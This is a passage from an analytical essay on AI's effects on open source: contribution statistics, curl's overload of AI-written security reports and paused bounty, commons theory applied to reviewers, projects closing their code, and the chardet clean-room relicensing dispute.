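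The remaining repositories received more stars and more contributions each, and a growing share were forks of existing projects. Lefrere and colleagues suggest that users can now get ordinary code from a model, so only better projects still attract attention. They also suggest that firms now see less point in keeping many small repositories open as advertising, or that firms don't want to help train competing AI systems. These explanations are all plausible, but the data can't distinguish between them. Developers might also have moved some work to private repositories, in which case the public lost access to it even though developers wrote just as much code.

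Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new public repositories, excluding forks (copies of existing projects), grew steadily from 2019 to 2024, then rose well above that trend from early 2025. Lefrere and colleagues' result can still be right, because GitHub grew from over 80 million users in 2022 to over 180 million developers in 2025. The average person could be active in fewer public repositories while the total number kept growing. Lefrere and colleagues' data also end at about the time the recent acceleration began.

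A new repository is a weak sign that somebody has shared something useful. Demirer and colleagues noticed that people create many repositories, and even whole accounts, just to try out a coding tool. They also looked at app stores, where use is easier to observe. Since 2025, developers have released more new apps on Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores, especially Apple's and Chrome's, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased. The share of new apps with almost no users has risen. On SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, the number of new programs has hardly changed.

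These apps are often commercial, so they are an imperfect guide to open source. If open-source projects follow the same pattern, the extra repositories add little to what other people can use. Demirer and colleagues raise the more hopeful possibility that users need time to discover new software. The 30% rise in releases among people who adopted AI tools is better evidence of a real increase, since publishing a release usually means the developer expects somebody to use it.

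### Volunteers, and newcomers who stay

None of these studies gives a comparable figure for the number of volunteers. The closest measure of cooperation between strangers is GitHub's count of pushes and pull requests from developers in one country or economy to public repositories in another. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* reports that this count rose by 16% in the first quarter of 2026, the second-fastest quarterly growth since 2020. The fastest was in spring 2020, during the pandemic, and the third-fastest, 9%, was in the first quarter after ChatGPT's release. But the count measures activity, so it would rise if the same people started using agents, even with no new volunteers.

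Paid work also makes the measurements harder to interpret. When a company gives its staff coding agents, their contributions to the projects it relies on may double while volunteers elsewhere give up. Lefrere and colleagues' independent group is the closest to a sample of volunteers, and its members were active in fewer public repositories on average after 2022. Some may have stopped contributing, or most may have continued with fewer projects each. The average doesn't show which, and the two would have very different consequences for a small project that depends on one person.

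The measurements are weaker still for newcomers. GitHub's *What to expect for open source in 2026* (2026) describes many of the platform's new developers as beginners and warns that the influx can burden projects. This is evidence that people are arriving, but we can't tell from it whether they come back after a first pull request, and new maintainers eventually come from the contributors who stay.

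Projects often mark easy tasks as "good first issues" to help people start. Experienced contributors often do these tasks, according to earlier research cited in *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (2026), so counting completed tasks doesn't reliably measure recruitment. A better measure would be the share of each year's first-time contributors who make an accepted change the following year. Demirer and colleagues' study can't provide this figure because it included only people who had been active for at least eleven weeks before adopting a tool.

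There are some reasons to expect retention to fall. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) found that maintainers of 294 widely used projects accepted a smaller share of pull requests after 2025, and that the share fell most for one-time contributors. GitHub has also given maintainers new ways to cap or block pull requests from outsiders, which save maintainers time but can also keep out genuine beginners. But a beginner with a good model can now understand an unfamiliar project much faster, and in Italy novices were the ones who contributed less without ChatGPT. A developer who finds the first contribution easier may be more likely to make a second. We can't tell from the number of pull requests which effect is larger.

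### The fall in questions on Stack Overflow

The clearest fall in public contribution was on the question site Stack Overflow rather than on GitHub. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was about 25% lower than it would otherwise have been. They compared the site with similar Russian- and Chinese-language sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where the early model was less useful.

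The site had not recovered by May 2025, when people were asking about as few questions a month as when it was new, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer.

Two other studies, which Lefrere and colleagues summarise, examined which activity declined. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) found that traffic and questions fell most on subjects where ChatGPT was strongest, and that the quality of answers declined. Bonabi and colleagues note that the study found no such fall on Reddit. Quinn and Gutt (2025) studied the wider network of question sites that includes Stack Overflow and found that the drop came mainly from occasional users. Committed members cut back much less, and the remaining questions were harder and more unusual. This would happen if people asked a model first and posted only when it failed to help.

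A fall in questions needn't mean a fall in shared code, because people do the two things for different reasons. A model can give someone the answer to a question in seconds, but it doesn't replace the reasons for publishing a package. Someone who publishes one has already solved the problem and wants other people to use the solution or see who wrote it. Programmers can even use the time they save by not waiting for answers to write more code. In the Italian study, access to ChatGPT was associated with more discussion on GitHub, where people talk about a particular project's code and a general answer is often not enough.

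The loss on Stack Overflow still matters to open source because an answer in a private chat doesn't help other people who later have the same problem. Maintainers also learned from the public questions which parts of their software confused people, and users discovered packages through the answers. Koren and colleagues count such contact among maintainers' rewards. If they are right about its importance, a decline in shared packages could follow the one on Stack Overflow. The GitHub data don't show such a decline yet, but they don't rule it out.

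### Have people stopped sharing because of AI training?

These studies offer little direct evidence of why contributors acted as they did, because Lefrere, Bonabi, Daniotti, Demirer and their co-authors worked from records of activity. An owner may remove a repository from public view because of a new job, a new baby or an objection to AI training.

Bui and colleagues' study (2024) comes closest to supporting the critics' claim. Lefrere and colleagues report that it compared attitudes to AI in Western online communities, such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, with those in Chinese ones. Active Western contributors objected mainly on moral and political grounds. They felt that companies were exploiting their unpaid work to train commercial models without consent or compensation, and this weakened their trust and their motivation to contribute. Chinese contributors complained more about bugs and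 false answers. The study is good evidence that the resentment exists, but it doesn't show how many people acted on it or how much code they would otherwise have shared.

Other surveys asked different questions. Xiao and colleagues asked developers about the concerns behind projects' rules on using AI tools. In Xu and colleagues' survey, three of the 32 practitioners expected unethical sourcing to damage open-source communities, but this was a prediction about other people. The few dozen users and organisations who had withdrawn code from The Stack by late 2023 did act on an objection, but their withdrawal does not show that they stopped publishing code.

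The pattern on GitHub gives the resentment theory little support. If anger about unpaid work were the main cause of the fall in public repositories, unpaid developers should have cut back the most, but in Lefrere and colleagues' data, organisation-linked developers did. This comparison is only suggestive because the organisation-linked group includes some volunteers. Firms may also have closed repositories for commercial reasons while a smaller number of volunteers left in protest.

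A better survey would ask the same developers each year what they had published, what they had kept private and why, then check the answers against their public record. The check matters because Omidmand and Nosratabadi found that stated motives only weakly predict effort. The survey would also need to recruit beyond GitHub, since a sample of current users would miss anyone who left the site over AI training.

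## curl and the flood of AI-written contributions: maintainers' time as the resource that runs out

AI tools have made it much quicker to write a pull request or a bug report, but a maintainer still has to read each one and decide what to do with it. At curl, the data-transfer tool, this work grew so heavy that in July 2026 the maintainers stopped accepting security reports for a month.

Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish programmer, has run curl for almost thirty years. He estimates that about thirty billion copies are in use, in phones, cars, televisions, printers and other devices. Companies that buy support contracts pay for him to work on curl full time. In 2025 the other six members of curl's security team worked on it part-time, and Stenberg guessed that they might have only three hours a week.

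### The bug bounty

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real security flaws. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. People submitted reports through HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, and an outside fund came to pay the rewards. Stenberg (2026) counted 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

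Most reports had always been wrong. Of the first 477, 73 (about 15%) described real vulnerabilities, 92 described ordinary bugs, and 311 described no bug at all. This was bearable while the team could dismiss a bad report in a few minutes, but chatbots made bad reports look credible. In May 2025 someone reported a flaw in how curl handled a new web protocol and attached output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. According to *Open source security in spite of AI*, Brockmeier's (2026) account of a talk by Stenberg, the function named in the report did not exist and the debugger output was fake.

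Stenberg estimated in the talk that one report in six used to be real, and that the share had dropped to one in 20 or 30. In 2025 each report occupied three or four people, often for half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours. If a report takes c person-hours and a share p of reports are real, the team spends

c / p

person-hours for every real flaw it learns about. With three people spending half an hour each, c is 1.5. One real report in six then means 9 person-hours per flaw, and one in 20 or 30 means 30 to 45.

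Stenberg tried other remedies before the bounty ended on 31 January 2026. He asked reporters on a form whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. Anyone he banned could open a new account the next day. He considered charging a fee for each report, but thought it would be a burden to run across many countries and would keep out some people with genuine findings.

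Stenberg suspected that money explained much of the problem. A reporter with a one-in-25 chance of the minimum reward would earn $20 per report on average, which is good pay if the only work is typing a prompt. But in HackerOne's comparison, report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly at three other open-source projects that paid bounties (Ruby, Node and Rails), while curl's rose sharply. Stenberg had no firm explanation for the difference.

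### Fewer false reports, more true ones

Stenberg noted in *curl security moves again* (2026) that security reports declined after curl stopped paying for them. But the project had moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so some reporters may not have found the new place to submit. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, and in March curl returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

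The reports then came back in greater numbers, and most were good. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the rate in April at about double that of 2025, with 15% to 16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities. Almost every reporter had used AI. People were now sending more reports for no reward, so money can't have been the main reason for the volume. Better models are the most likely reason the quality improved, because maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Ruby, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend.

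Finding each real flaw among the reports now took about as many hours as it had before 2025, but the total hours had grown. By late May curl was getting more than one report a day, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026). At 1.5 person-hours each, sorting them would take over ten person-hours a week. A true report also leads to more work than a false one, because somebody has to write a fix, work out when the flaw first appeared and publish an explanation. Stenberg was already working more than fifty hours a week, and his wife told him for the first time that she was worried about it.

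So the project paused most vulnerability reporting from 1 July to 3 August, accepting reports only from companies with support contracts, as Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). It still accepted other bug reports and pull requests. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg later called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers had used part of the month to review waiting pull requests and work on neglected code, which suggests what the security reports had pushed aside.

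AI has also made curl safer. In his May 2026 post *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg credited AI code scanners with 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months. Mythos is a model that Anthropic had held back from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. It flagged five vulnerabilities in curl, but the team confirmed only one, which was minor, and Stenberg concluded that the publicity around the model was mostly marketing. In September, however, an Anthropic researcher using the company's new scanner found a more serious flaw, which in rare conditions could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. curl shipped the fix in October along with fixes for 21 lesser vulnerabilities, as Stenberg had announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

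Even accurate reports from the same scanner needed a lot of sorting. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) describes an email of 5 November in which Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities at once, at curl's request. The team judged that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. The last report was wrong, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described. Almost two weeks later, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing. Stenberg remarked that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into, often by combining options in ways that nobody would.

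By mid-November the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as the bounty had brought in over almost seven years. Fixing them is worthwhile, because attackers can run the same scanners. But the maintainers can't keep up this pace, and since 26 October they have asked people to report minor and medium flaws in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that attackers will also learn of these flaws earlier.

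### 294 projects compared with a forecast

In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, published in July 2026, Sadia Afroz and colleagues looked for similar strain in more than two million pull requests and issues (bug reports and other requests) from 294 popular GitHub projects, covering 2023 to 2025. "Slop" means low-quality AI output, and a DDoS attack uses many computers to send a server so many requests that it can't answer genuine ones.

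The researchers compared 2025 with a forecast because they had no group of similar projects unaffected by AI. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 and used it to forecast 2025. They treated any gap between the forecast and the actual figures as a possible effect of AI.

| Contributors | Pull requests against forecast | Share merged against forecast |
|---|---|---|
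| All | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| Those with more than one contribution | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| Those with only one | +5.84% | −18.18% |

The large fall for one-time contributors implies that maintainers merged about 41% of their pull requests instead of the forecast 50%. But only about 25 of the roughly 520 additional pull requests a week came from one-time contributors, or one per project every twelve weeks. Nearly all the rest came from people who had contributed before. One project, Kibana, received 181 more pull requests a week in 2025 than in 2024, which equals about a third of the excess. Kibana belongs to a software company, Elastic, so many of these probably came from its staff.

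Afroz and colleagues had expected the number of issues to rise as well, but it ran 8.12% below the forecast, though it rebounded late in the year. They suggest that AI tools for writing code matured before tools for finding bugs. That would fit what happened at curl, where the flood of accurate reports began in March 2026. However, the issue figures failed a placebo test. When the researchers set the date of the change to January 2024, the model detected no change in pull requests but did detect one in issues, so issue numbers were already departing from their earlier pattern before 2025.

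The pull-request results have weaknesses too. Developers did not all start using AI on 1 January 2025, and anything else that changed that year, such as GitHub's own growth, would also show up as a gap. The figures in the table are slightly inconsistent. The mix of contributors hardly changed, so the merge rate for everyone should have fallen by an amount between the falls for the two groups, but it fell by less than either. Separate forecasts and weightings may explain this, but the inconsistency is a reason to treat the sizes as rough.

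A lower merge rate doesn't prove that the code got worse, because maintainers with too much to read may reject strangers' work more readily or leave it unanswered. In that case, newcomers would have less of their work merged through no fault of their own.

### Hardin's pasture

The phrase "tragedy of the commons" suits the flood of contributions much better than it suits training, because a false report takes hours of the team's time, while training a model on curl's code doesn't use up the code.

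*AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) explains the strain on reviewers using the example with which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made the phrase "tragedy of the commons" famous in 1968. A herder who adds a cow to a shared pasture gets all the profit from it, while all the herders share the damage from overgrazing, so each keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. In software, the contributor gets the benefit of a submission, while the reviewers supply the time.

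The same reasoning shows why cheap generation matters so much. Suppose a contributor gains b if a project accepts a change, has a probability p of success, and spends k on preparing it. Submitting makes sense for the contributor if

p × b > k.

Reviewers' time, r, does not appear in this condition. This mattered less before AI, because k was high. If acceptance is worth ten hours' work to the contributor and a plausible change takes five hours to write, submitting it makes sense only if the chance of acceptance is above 50%. If an agent cuts the work to six minutes, a chance of just over 1% is enough. Reviewers who spend an hour on each such submission could spend almost a hundred hours for every one they accept. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the effort of writing code used to protect reviewers, though nobody had planned it that way.

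Better AI review would help, but it might not be enough. If a tool halves the review time per submission and submissions quadruple, reviewers still spend twice as long in total. Baltes and colleagues point out that total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a human has to check any part of each one.

The comparison with the pasture is imperfect. Hardin's herders eventually lose their own grazing, but someone who sends one report to curl and disappears loses nothing when the maintainers burn out. A closer match may be the pollution Hardin's essay also discusses, where people put something harmful into a shared resource. Unlike grazing, though, a good pull request improves the code for everyone, so simply reducing the number of contributions would lose useful ones too.

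Duplicate bug reports come closest to pure waste, because the tenth report of a bug takes up maintainers' time and adds nothing to the first. On the Linux kernel's security mailing list, different people ran the same AI tools and reported the same bugs. Baltes and colleagues report that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable".

Maintainers can also stop accepting reports, as curl did in July. No licence obliges them to fix anything, but refusing valid reports leaves users exposed and would damage the reputation that persuades companies to buy support. If curl declines to list a minor vulnerability in the public catalogue that the industry uses, the person who found it can appeal and have somebody else list it.

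The companies that rely on curl did little to add to its capacity. In July, only companies with a support contract could have a vulnerability report handled, yet no new company bought one. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried. Another possibility is that each company was free riding, counting on the volunteers and existing customers to keep curl safe.

### Ostrom's rules, applied to reviewers

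Hardin's story ends in ruin because the herders never talk to each other. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied real communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight principles common to those that lasted. Baltes and colleagues translate them into proposals for software projects. The table compares these with curl's practice as Stenberg describes it.

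| Ostrom's principle | Proposal for software | At curl |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | State what evidence a contribution needs before anyone reviews it | Pull requests must first pass about 200 automated checks |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Ask little of a spelling fix and a lot of a change to login code | Only reports of serious flaws stay private |
| Users help make the rules | Contributors and reviewers set the requirements together | Stenberg has the final say |
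| Monitoring | Check automatically that the test for a bug fix fails on the old code | Public labels show the status of each report |
| Graduated sanctions | Return incomplete work first, and restrict people only if they keep breaking the rules | Immediate bans and public ridicule for slop |
| Ways to settle disputes | Name a maintainer who decides appeals | Anyone may challenge a severity rating |
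| Outside respect for the group's rules | Hosting sites give maintainers control over what arrives | Rules of the vulnerability catalogue demanded answers to some critical reports even in July |
| Several levels of organisation | Foundations collect measurements from many projects | curl belongs to no foundation |

The first of these has clearly helped curl. Stenberg said in January that AI-written pull requests were not a problem there, because no human needs to look at one until the automated checks pass. Security reports are harder to screen. Baltes and colleagues want reporters to supply a test case that reproduces the bug, and AI has made such test cases easy to produce. But a test case shows only that a bug exists. Maintainers still have to judge whether it endangers anybody, which was most of the work on the 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner.

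Sanctions are the part of Ostrom's approach that is hardest to apply to open source. Her villagers knew their neighbours and expected to deal with them for decades, so a small fine and a bad reputation could change somebody's behaviour. A stranger with a disposable account has no reason to fear either. Monitoring is also difficult, because a project cannot keep a record of someone who returns under another name. The principles probably work best among regular contributors, who sent most of the additional pull requests according to Afroz and colleagues' figures. This makes Ostrom's approach more promising than curl's experience with anonymous reporters suggests. Baltes and colleagues have not tested their proposals, and ask projects to measure review effort and defects before and after adopting them.

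### Crawlers and server capacity

AI companies also use up projects' server capacity with crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically. Brockmeier reports that Stenberg put the traffic to curl's site at 75 terabytes a month, most of it from bots. At an illustrative price of five cents per gigabyte, that traffic would cost $3,750 a month.

curl doesn't pay this, because a sponsor provides a content-delivery network, a set of servers around the world that hold copies of the site. Stenberg said many other projects were less fortunate, but he gave no figures for them. His own total includes bots of every kind, so it doesn't show how much traffic comes from companies training AI.

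The complaint about depletion applies directly to AI companies to the extent that their crawlers use up projects' server capacity. The companies are at most indirectly responsible for false reports to curl, which come from people using AI tools. Crawlers could also use much less capacity. Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, can copy a whole repository with its history in one download, so opening every page of a project's website separately is wasteful.

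Operators can defend a website with the methods that Afroz and colleagues list for denial-of-service attacks. They can filter out suspicious traffic, admit visitors with a good record, spread requests over more servers, or give each visitor's browser a small task before showing the page. A one-second task adds three seconds for a person reading three pages, but more than eleven days of computing for a crawler that requests a million. These methods can also block search engines, archives and people with old browsers.

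A shortage of server capacity is easier to fix than a shortage of reviewers, since a sponsor can add capacity within days. A sponsor can also pay for more reviewers, but they would need a long time to learn curl's 176,000 lines of code well enough to judge a security report.

### Disclosure, bans and limits on newcomers

Most projects have no written rules about AI. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 popular GitHub repositories and found AI policies in 118. Of these policies, 51% welcome AI-assisted contributions, 27% permit them and 22% discourage them. About half require contributors to disclose AI use, and 74% require a person to be involved, usually by checking the work and taking responsibility for it.

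Afroz and colleagues collected eleven measures from interviews with maintainers, then asked 229 maintainers and contributors how likely their projects were to adopt each one.

| Measure | Likely or very likely to adopt | Effort for the project |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter automated tests and security checks | 73% | low |
| Closing submissions with obvious red flags without review | 71% | low |
| Making contributors show that they understand their change | 67% | medium |
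| Requiring disclosure of AI use | 63% | low |
| Asking for a plan or permission before review | 62% | medium |
| Fitting the AI policy to the project's purpose | 60% | medium |
| Flagging risky submissions, for instance by account age or size | 58% | medium |
| Using AI reviewers as a first filter | 48% | high |
| Judging the contributor's plan before or instead of the code | 43% | high |
| Verifying identity or requiring an endorsement | 39% | high |
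| Sharing the sorting work among more people | 34% | high |

Measures that take more effort get less support, as one would expect from people already short of time. The least popular measure is the only one aimed mainly at bringing in more human reviewers, and it needs volunteers that most projects don't have. The answers are about intentions, and the people most annoyed by AI submissions may have been the most willing to respond.

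Disclosing AI use takes an honest contributor one sentence. ESLint, a widely used tool for checking JavaScript code, requires it so that maintainers can understand the context and review the work appropriately. But the rule depends on honesty, and curl's reporters stopped being honest almost immediately. The rule probably works better for pull requests from regular contributors, who have a reputation to protect. Baltes and colleagues would apply the same evidence requirements to every contribution, so that nobody gains by hiding AI use.

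Some projects go further and ban AI-written code. The typesetting program Typst refuses contributions that a model implemented, and the photo manager Immich asks people not to send them because they need so much correction. A ban is hard to enforce because maintainers cannot reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a careful change, and it also turns away good fixes. Afroz and colleagues' survey did not ask about outright bans. Stenberg thinks a ban would be reckless for security reports, because a vulnerability is just as real when AI finds it.

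In June 2026 GitHub began letting maintainers limit how many pull requests someone without write access can have open at once. The survey didn't cover this measure either. It seems one of the fairer ones, because it restricts people who mass-produce changes but rarely affects genuine beginners, who seldom have more than one or two waiting. A limit within one project doesn't stop someone from sending a single careless change to each of 300 projects. Only GitHub could easily see that pattern, and the contribution counts on its public profiles are part of what attracts such people.

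Stricter measures affect newcomers most. A first pull request is often clumsy or too large and comes from an account with little history, so the rules projects use to spot slop can easily flag it. Asking the author to explain the change is a better test, but an AI can write the explanation too. Stenberg described asking bug reporters questions and getting polite apologies that a chatbot had evidently written. A live conversation would be harder to fake, but it would take more of the maintainers' time.

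Afroz and colleagues also read the mailing list where open-source mentors discuss their work with beginners. One mentor's project had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten years, and another mentor reported that several groups within the Python community were taking a year off because of burnout. A mentor explained that reviewing code used to be a way of teaching, because a beginner's mistakes revealed what the person had misunderstood. AI-written code hides those misunderstandings, and reviewing it can feel like working for a machine.

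Afroz and colleagues call the danger a "rigidity trap". Excluding outsiders gives maintainers relief within days, as curl's quiet July did, though curl still accepted pull requests that month. The harm takes much longer to appear, because people usually contribute for years before they take over a project. A project could look healthy for most of that time but have nobody ready to replace its maintainers when they retire.

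## Cal.com, tldraw and AI rewrites: when projects close their code

curl's automated tests spare its maintainers from reading broken pull requests. In 2026 developers found that good tests also carry a risk, because a coding agent can use them to build a replacement for the whole project. Some people wondered whether open-source companies should publish less. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its code in April, though it gave a different reason.

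People can also use AI agents to rewrite a program and release it under another licence. The maintainer of chardet, a widely used Python library, did this in March, and the original author objected. Such rewrites threaten copyleft licences more than permissive ones.

### How an agent replaces a program

In February 2026 the internet company Cloudflare announced that one engineer had rebuilt Next.js, a popular free toolkit for building websites, in under a week. Vercel maintains Next.js and makes its money by hosting sites built with it. Next.js packages sites in a format that suits Vercel's servers, so rival hosts have to do extra work to run them. Cloudflare built its version, called vinext, to avoid that extra work.

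The engineer described his method in a company post (Faulkner, in *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week*). He spent a couple of hours planning the design with Claude, Anthropic's model. He then picked one feature at a time and had the model write the code and some tests. He kept the code if it passed, and otherwise gave the model the error messages and had it try again. After more than 800 sessions and about $1,100 in model fees, vinext covered 94% of the functions that Next.js offers to programmers.

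Many of the tests came directly from Next.js. A test runs part of a program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. For a date-handling routine, one test might require that a month after 31 January 2026 is 28 February. Such a test records how the maintainers decided to handle an awkward case that the documentation may not mention. Tests also let an agent check its own version, and with thousands of them it can find and fix most of its mistakes without asking a person. Faulkner credited Next.js's tests and documentation with making the project possible, and thought it would have gone much worse without them.

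Passing the tests proves only that the new program behaves correctly in the cases they cover. According to *The value of open source* (Bleasel, 2026), Vercel reported seven security flaws in vinext in its first week, and the security firm Hacktron found 24. Gergely pointed out in the software newsletter *The Pulse* that the "customers running it in production" in Cloudflare's announcement were one trial site with little traffic. The first beta version came about 20 weeks later. Vinext has since reached version 1.0, and Cloudflare now recommends it as the default way to run Next.js sites on its servers. The week of work produced a rough draft, but even with the months of repair that followed, the job took far less time than the years Gergely thinks it would have taken without AI.

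### tldraw's private tests

The day after Cloudflare's announcement, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about a proposal at tldraw, which makes a drawing tool for websites, to move the project's tests to a private repository. The aim was apparently to stop anyone from doing the same to tldraw. Willison then corrected his post (Willison, 2026, *tldraw issue*) because the maintainer said the proposal had been "more of a joke". A companion proposal, to translate the source code into Traditional Chinese so that agents couldn't copy it, was more obviously a joke.

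The maintainer gave serious reasons for leaving the tests where they were. Splitting them from the code would slow tldraw's development, and he thought the company's value lay in making good decisions about the product, regardless of how the code was written. tldraw is also a poor example of an open-source project closing, because it wasn't open source to begin with. Anyone can read its code, but tldraw (2026) describes it as "source available", and commercial users need a licence from the company.

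Private tests are older than coding agents. Gergely notes that SQLite, a free database, publishes its basic tests but keeps its most thorough set private and sells access to it. Keeping tests private makes a faithful copy harder to build, but outside contributors can't run those tests on their own changes.

### Cal.com and security

After five years as an open source project, Cal.com announced that it would close its code. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet gave security as the only reason. Pumfleet argued that finding a flaw in a program used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but AI can now scan public code systematically, so publishing the code was "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". Pumfleet didn't mention AI training or the risk that a competitor would rebuild the product.

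The danger is real, but defenders can run the same scanners, as curl's maintainers did. It's FOSS objected that Cal.com treated AI only as an attacker's tool. FOSS Force called the decision "security through obscurity", the old mistake of relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. Discourse (2026), which makes forum software and faces the same scanners, said it would keep its code open. Cal.com's best answer was that different scanners find different flaws, so a company can never be sure it has found them all, and an attacker needs only one.

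Closing the code probably protects Cal.com more than it would protect a company whose program people install on their own computers. Mandel, Choksi and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do*, report that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solved 56.9% of a set of problems that involved analysing unfamiliar compiled programs, at about $13.50 each. A company that ships such a program gains little secrecy by withholding the source code. Cal.com runs its service on its own servers, so outsiders can send requests and study the replies but can't inspect the program.

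Security may not have been the whole explanation. Pumfleet acknowledged that the code Cal.com ran already differed a great deal from the public version, and that the company had rewritten core parts such as logins and data handling. Attackers reading the public code would therefore have learned less about the live service than the vault comparison implies. Cal.com also had a commercial motive. Bleasel considers it the kind of company that AI rewrites threaten most, because it sold a cheaper, open alternative to an established product and anyone can now build another. Cal.com left a version called Cal.diy under the MIT licence, without the features for teams, automated workflows and company logins. Businesses pay for those features, so leaving them out protects sales as well as data. None of this shows that Pumfleet was insincere, since a company can have a good security reason for a decision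 that also suits its business.

### Closing code because of AI training

Daniel Saidi, who maintains more than 20 open-source projects, did name AI training as a reason. In October 2026 he archived his OnboardingKit package and replaced it with a closed-source one that needs a licence, which has free and paid plans. He expected to do the same with other projects. In *Closing Up* (Saidi, 2026), he objected that everything he published became "training data for models that will help others build the same thing". He accepted that a permissive licence allows this, but said it felt different from sharing code with other developers.

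Saidi's other reason was that fewer people now reported problems, sent changes or gave feedback, so he was maintaining projects "in a vacuum". This is the loss of engagement that Koren and colleagues predicted, although he didn't blame AI for it. Companies can still train AI on the old versions, which remain public under the MIT licence. Closing the code keeps only his future work from them, and he may now earn something from that work.

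Nobody seems to have counted how many projects have closed because of AI. Counting would be difficult because maintainers rarely explain such decisions. A study of 16,221 Java projects on GitHub, cited in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026), found that the reasons for licence changes are seldom on record. In the Linux Foundation's survey, more companies had opened up their main product than had closed it, which doesn't suggest a rush to close.

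Companies were already restricting their licences before coding agents existed. Elastic and Redis, which make database software, did so because cloud companies were selling hosted versions of their products, and both later returned to an open-source licence. A company that closes its code now might have done so without AI. To show that AI was the cause, one would want evidence that AI had made a threat worse and that closing the code reduced it. Cal.com's closure partly meets this test. Saidi's meets it for future code, but the lack of feedback alone might have made him stop.

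### chardet and the clean room

chardet works out which character encoding a piece of text uses, for instance whether it is in a Japanese or a Western European format. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, a milder relative of the GPL. Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. In 2015 Python's developers considered including it in the language's standard library, but the LGPL stood in the way. In early March 2026 Blanchard released version 7, which he had rewritten with Claude in five days, under the MIT licence. It was up to 41 times faster than its predecessor.

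Pilgrim, who had left public life on the internet in 2011, returned to object. He wrote that the maintainers had no right to change the licence because "they had ample exposure to the originally licensed code" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*).

Pilgrim was referring to the clean-room method of copying what a program does without copying its code. One team studies the original and writes a specification. A second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from that specification. Compaq used it in 1982 to reproduce the built-in software of IBM's personal computer. The method avoids infringement because copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, and people who have never seen the code can't have copied it.

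Blanchard admitted that he hadn't used a true clean room. He had worked on the old code for more than a decade before writing the specification, and Claude's training data included chardet. When he asked Claude to describe the old program from memory, it explained the main design in detail but got the hierarchy of components wrong and invented names for some things that had none. In a true clean room, a human programmer who remembered that much about the old program would not be allowed to write the new one.

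Claude also read some of the old code during the rewrite. Blanchard had first told Pilgrim that the work began with no access to the old source. The full transcripts, which Blanchard later published, show that he directed Claude to a few old files that were mostly his own work, and that Claude opened others without being asked. One of the files it read had 567 lines, 510 of them written by Blanchard. By then the part that detects encodings was finished.

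Mandel and colleagues suspect that, unless companies disclose their training data, "every AI clean room may be at least a little dirty". Even if a company keeps the source code out of the agent's working folder, it can't remove it from the model's weights if the model was trained on it. The claim to a clean room would be much stronger for a little-known program written after the model's training ended.

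Blanchard replied that a clean room is "a means to an end, not the end itself", and that what matters is whether the new code copies the old. He compared the two versions with JPlag, a program for detecting plagiarism, and found at most 1.3% similarity. He also pointed out that the old version ran dozens of detectors side by side, while the new one passes text through twelve stages in turn. Richard Fontana, a lawyer who helped write the current GPL and LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new version to use the LGPL, because nobody had identified protected material from the old version in it. No court has ruled on the question, but Meeker, also a lawyer, wrote in *The Chardet Controversy* that Blanchard was probably right about copyright.

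But low similarity doesn't always mean that nothing was copied. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, gave the example of translating the code into Lisp, which would share almost no text with the original but which most people would still call a derivative. chardet's own history supports this, since Pilgrim had translated it from Mozilla's C++ code and its copyleft licence came with that code. Blanchard's evidence about the program's structure is therefore more persuasive than the similarity score.

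### How much a similarity score proves

Moumoula and colleagues tested such scores by asking agents to rewrite six copyleft Python projects. The agents could read the original code. In a first set of runs on one project, the initial rewrite took a median of 18 minutes, and after repairs every version passed the researchers' tests. The agents then produced 54 ground-up rewrites of the six projects. Forty-two of these (78%) had a JPlag similarity below 25%, and six (11%) were below 5%.

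Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a rewriter used the original and that the rewriter worked independently. Even if every independent rewrite scored below 25%, a score in that range would raise the probability of independence only to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.78) ≈ 56%.

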